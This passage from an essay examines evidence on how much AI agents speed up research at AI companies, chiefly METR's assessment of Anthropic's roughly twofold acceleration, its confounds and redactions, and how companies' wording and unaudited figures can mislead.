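Permissions also change in response to incidents. On 20 July, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service it used for training, then restored it with many more restrictions. In August, it began requiring its Astra model to run in a more secure research environment. These changes happened midway through the period covered by OpenAI's task records. They may have made some research tasks harder for agents or led researchers to delegate different tasks. The published averages don't separate these effects from improvements in the agents.

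### How much AI speeds up research at Anthropic

Success on individual tasks doesn't show how much faster a company reaches its goals. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tried to measure this for the development of AI models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for more than eleven weeks. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use.

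METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 times or 3 times as fast would not be surprising. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports the doubling without limiting it to well-specified tasks. That limit matters because models are still much weaker at work whose results a program can't check.

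The main public evidence of acceleration is Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmark scores. Its growth since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the estimate was about 1.7 before newer internal models were added, and that the acceleration is much harder to see in public models alone.

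METR had no otherwise identical company working without AI to compare with Anthropic, so it had to compare Anthropic with its own past. Anything else that changed in October 2025 could therefore confound the comparison. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration in late 2025, but thought that factors other than AI had probably contributed. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the total acceleration and called this substantially uncertain.

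A simple calculation shows what 80% would mean. If the old rate of progress is 1 and the new one is 2, AI is responsible for 0.8 of the extra 1. Without that added help, progress would be running at 1.2, so AI's extra contribution speeds it up by

$$\frac{2}{1.2} \approx 1.7$$

This measures only the additional help from AI since October 2025. Anthropic's researchers were already using AI before then, so a comparison with work done without AI could give a larger figure.

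METR also fitted the index to models from all developers, which lowered the acceleration to 1.4. It suggested that Anthropic's earlier results may have understated its models' ability, which would exaggerate the later growth, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others. Other developers also use AI in their research, so they aren't a clean comparison group.

METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training. A company can move twice as fast with agents that finish half of their tasks if people choose the tasks well and catch the failures, so these records do not show that agents were running the research.

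### Evidence that companies select

Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's assessment. METR says it could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative for those conclusions. Anthropic said it did this to withhold information that could speed up other developers. According to Bot Mutiny, the removed material included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

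The reason is credible, since a rival could use such information, but readers can still check only the analysis of benchmark scores, which by itself allows anything from a slight acceleration to nearly a tripling. They have to trust METR for the rest. METR took no payment from Anthropic except free tokens for the work, and it published the weaknesses of its own process. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic withdrew a planned check of how it divided computing power between capabilities and safety. One member of the METR team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

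A company can also mislead by its choice of wording. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic's public risk report in August said AI had sped up its research significantly, though "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version that METR read, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. The public wording was accurate for that number, but many readers would have taken it to mean well below two.

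The difference had consequences for safety. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Companies also have reasons to exaggerate. Tom's Hardware reports Anthropic's claim that Claude succeeded at 76% of its hardest and least specified coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. The figures were unaudited and appeared days after Anthropic filed to go public. Tom's Hardware also reports that Anthropic's typical engineer was merging eight times as much code as in 2021–2025. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* concedes that such a figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the amount of code, not its quality.

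Staff surveys about how much AI helps are no more reliable. METR (2026) gave little weight to one in Anthropic's February risk report, citing the small sample, the framing of the questions and people's poor record at estimating such effects. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* doubts that Anthropic's Mythos model produced a fourfold productivity gain. On one reading, that gain would be worth as much to Anthropic as having its technical staff do everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents, and the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its staff. These answers show that researchers value the agents highly, but the choice was hypothetical.

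Anthropic's gains shrink as the measure gets closer to finished research, from eight times the code, to a disputed fourfold gain in productivity, to about twice the rate of model improvement. The measures cover different periods, so the comparison is loose. One would also expect some shrinkage if agents write code much faster than people can choose experiments, find computing power for them and decide what the results mean.
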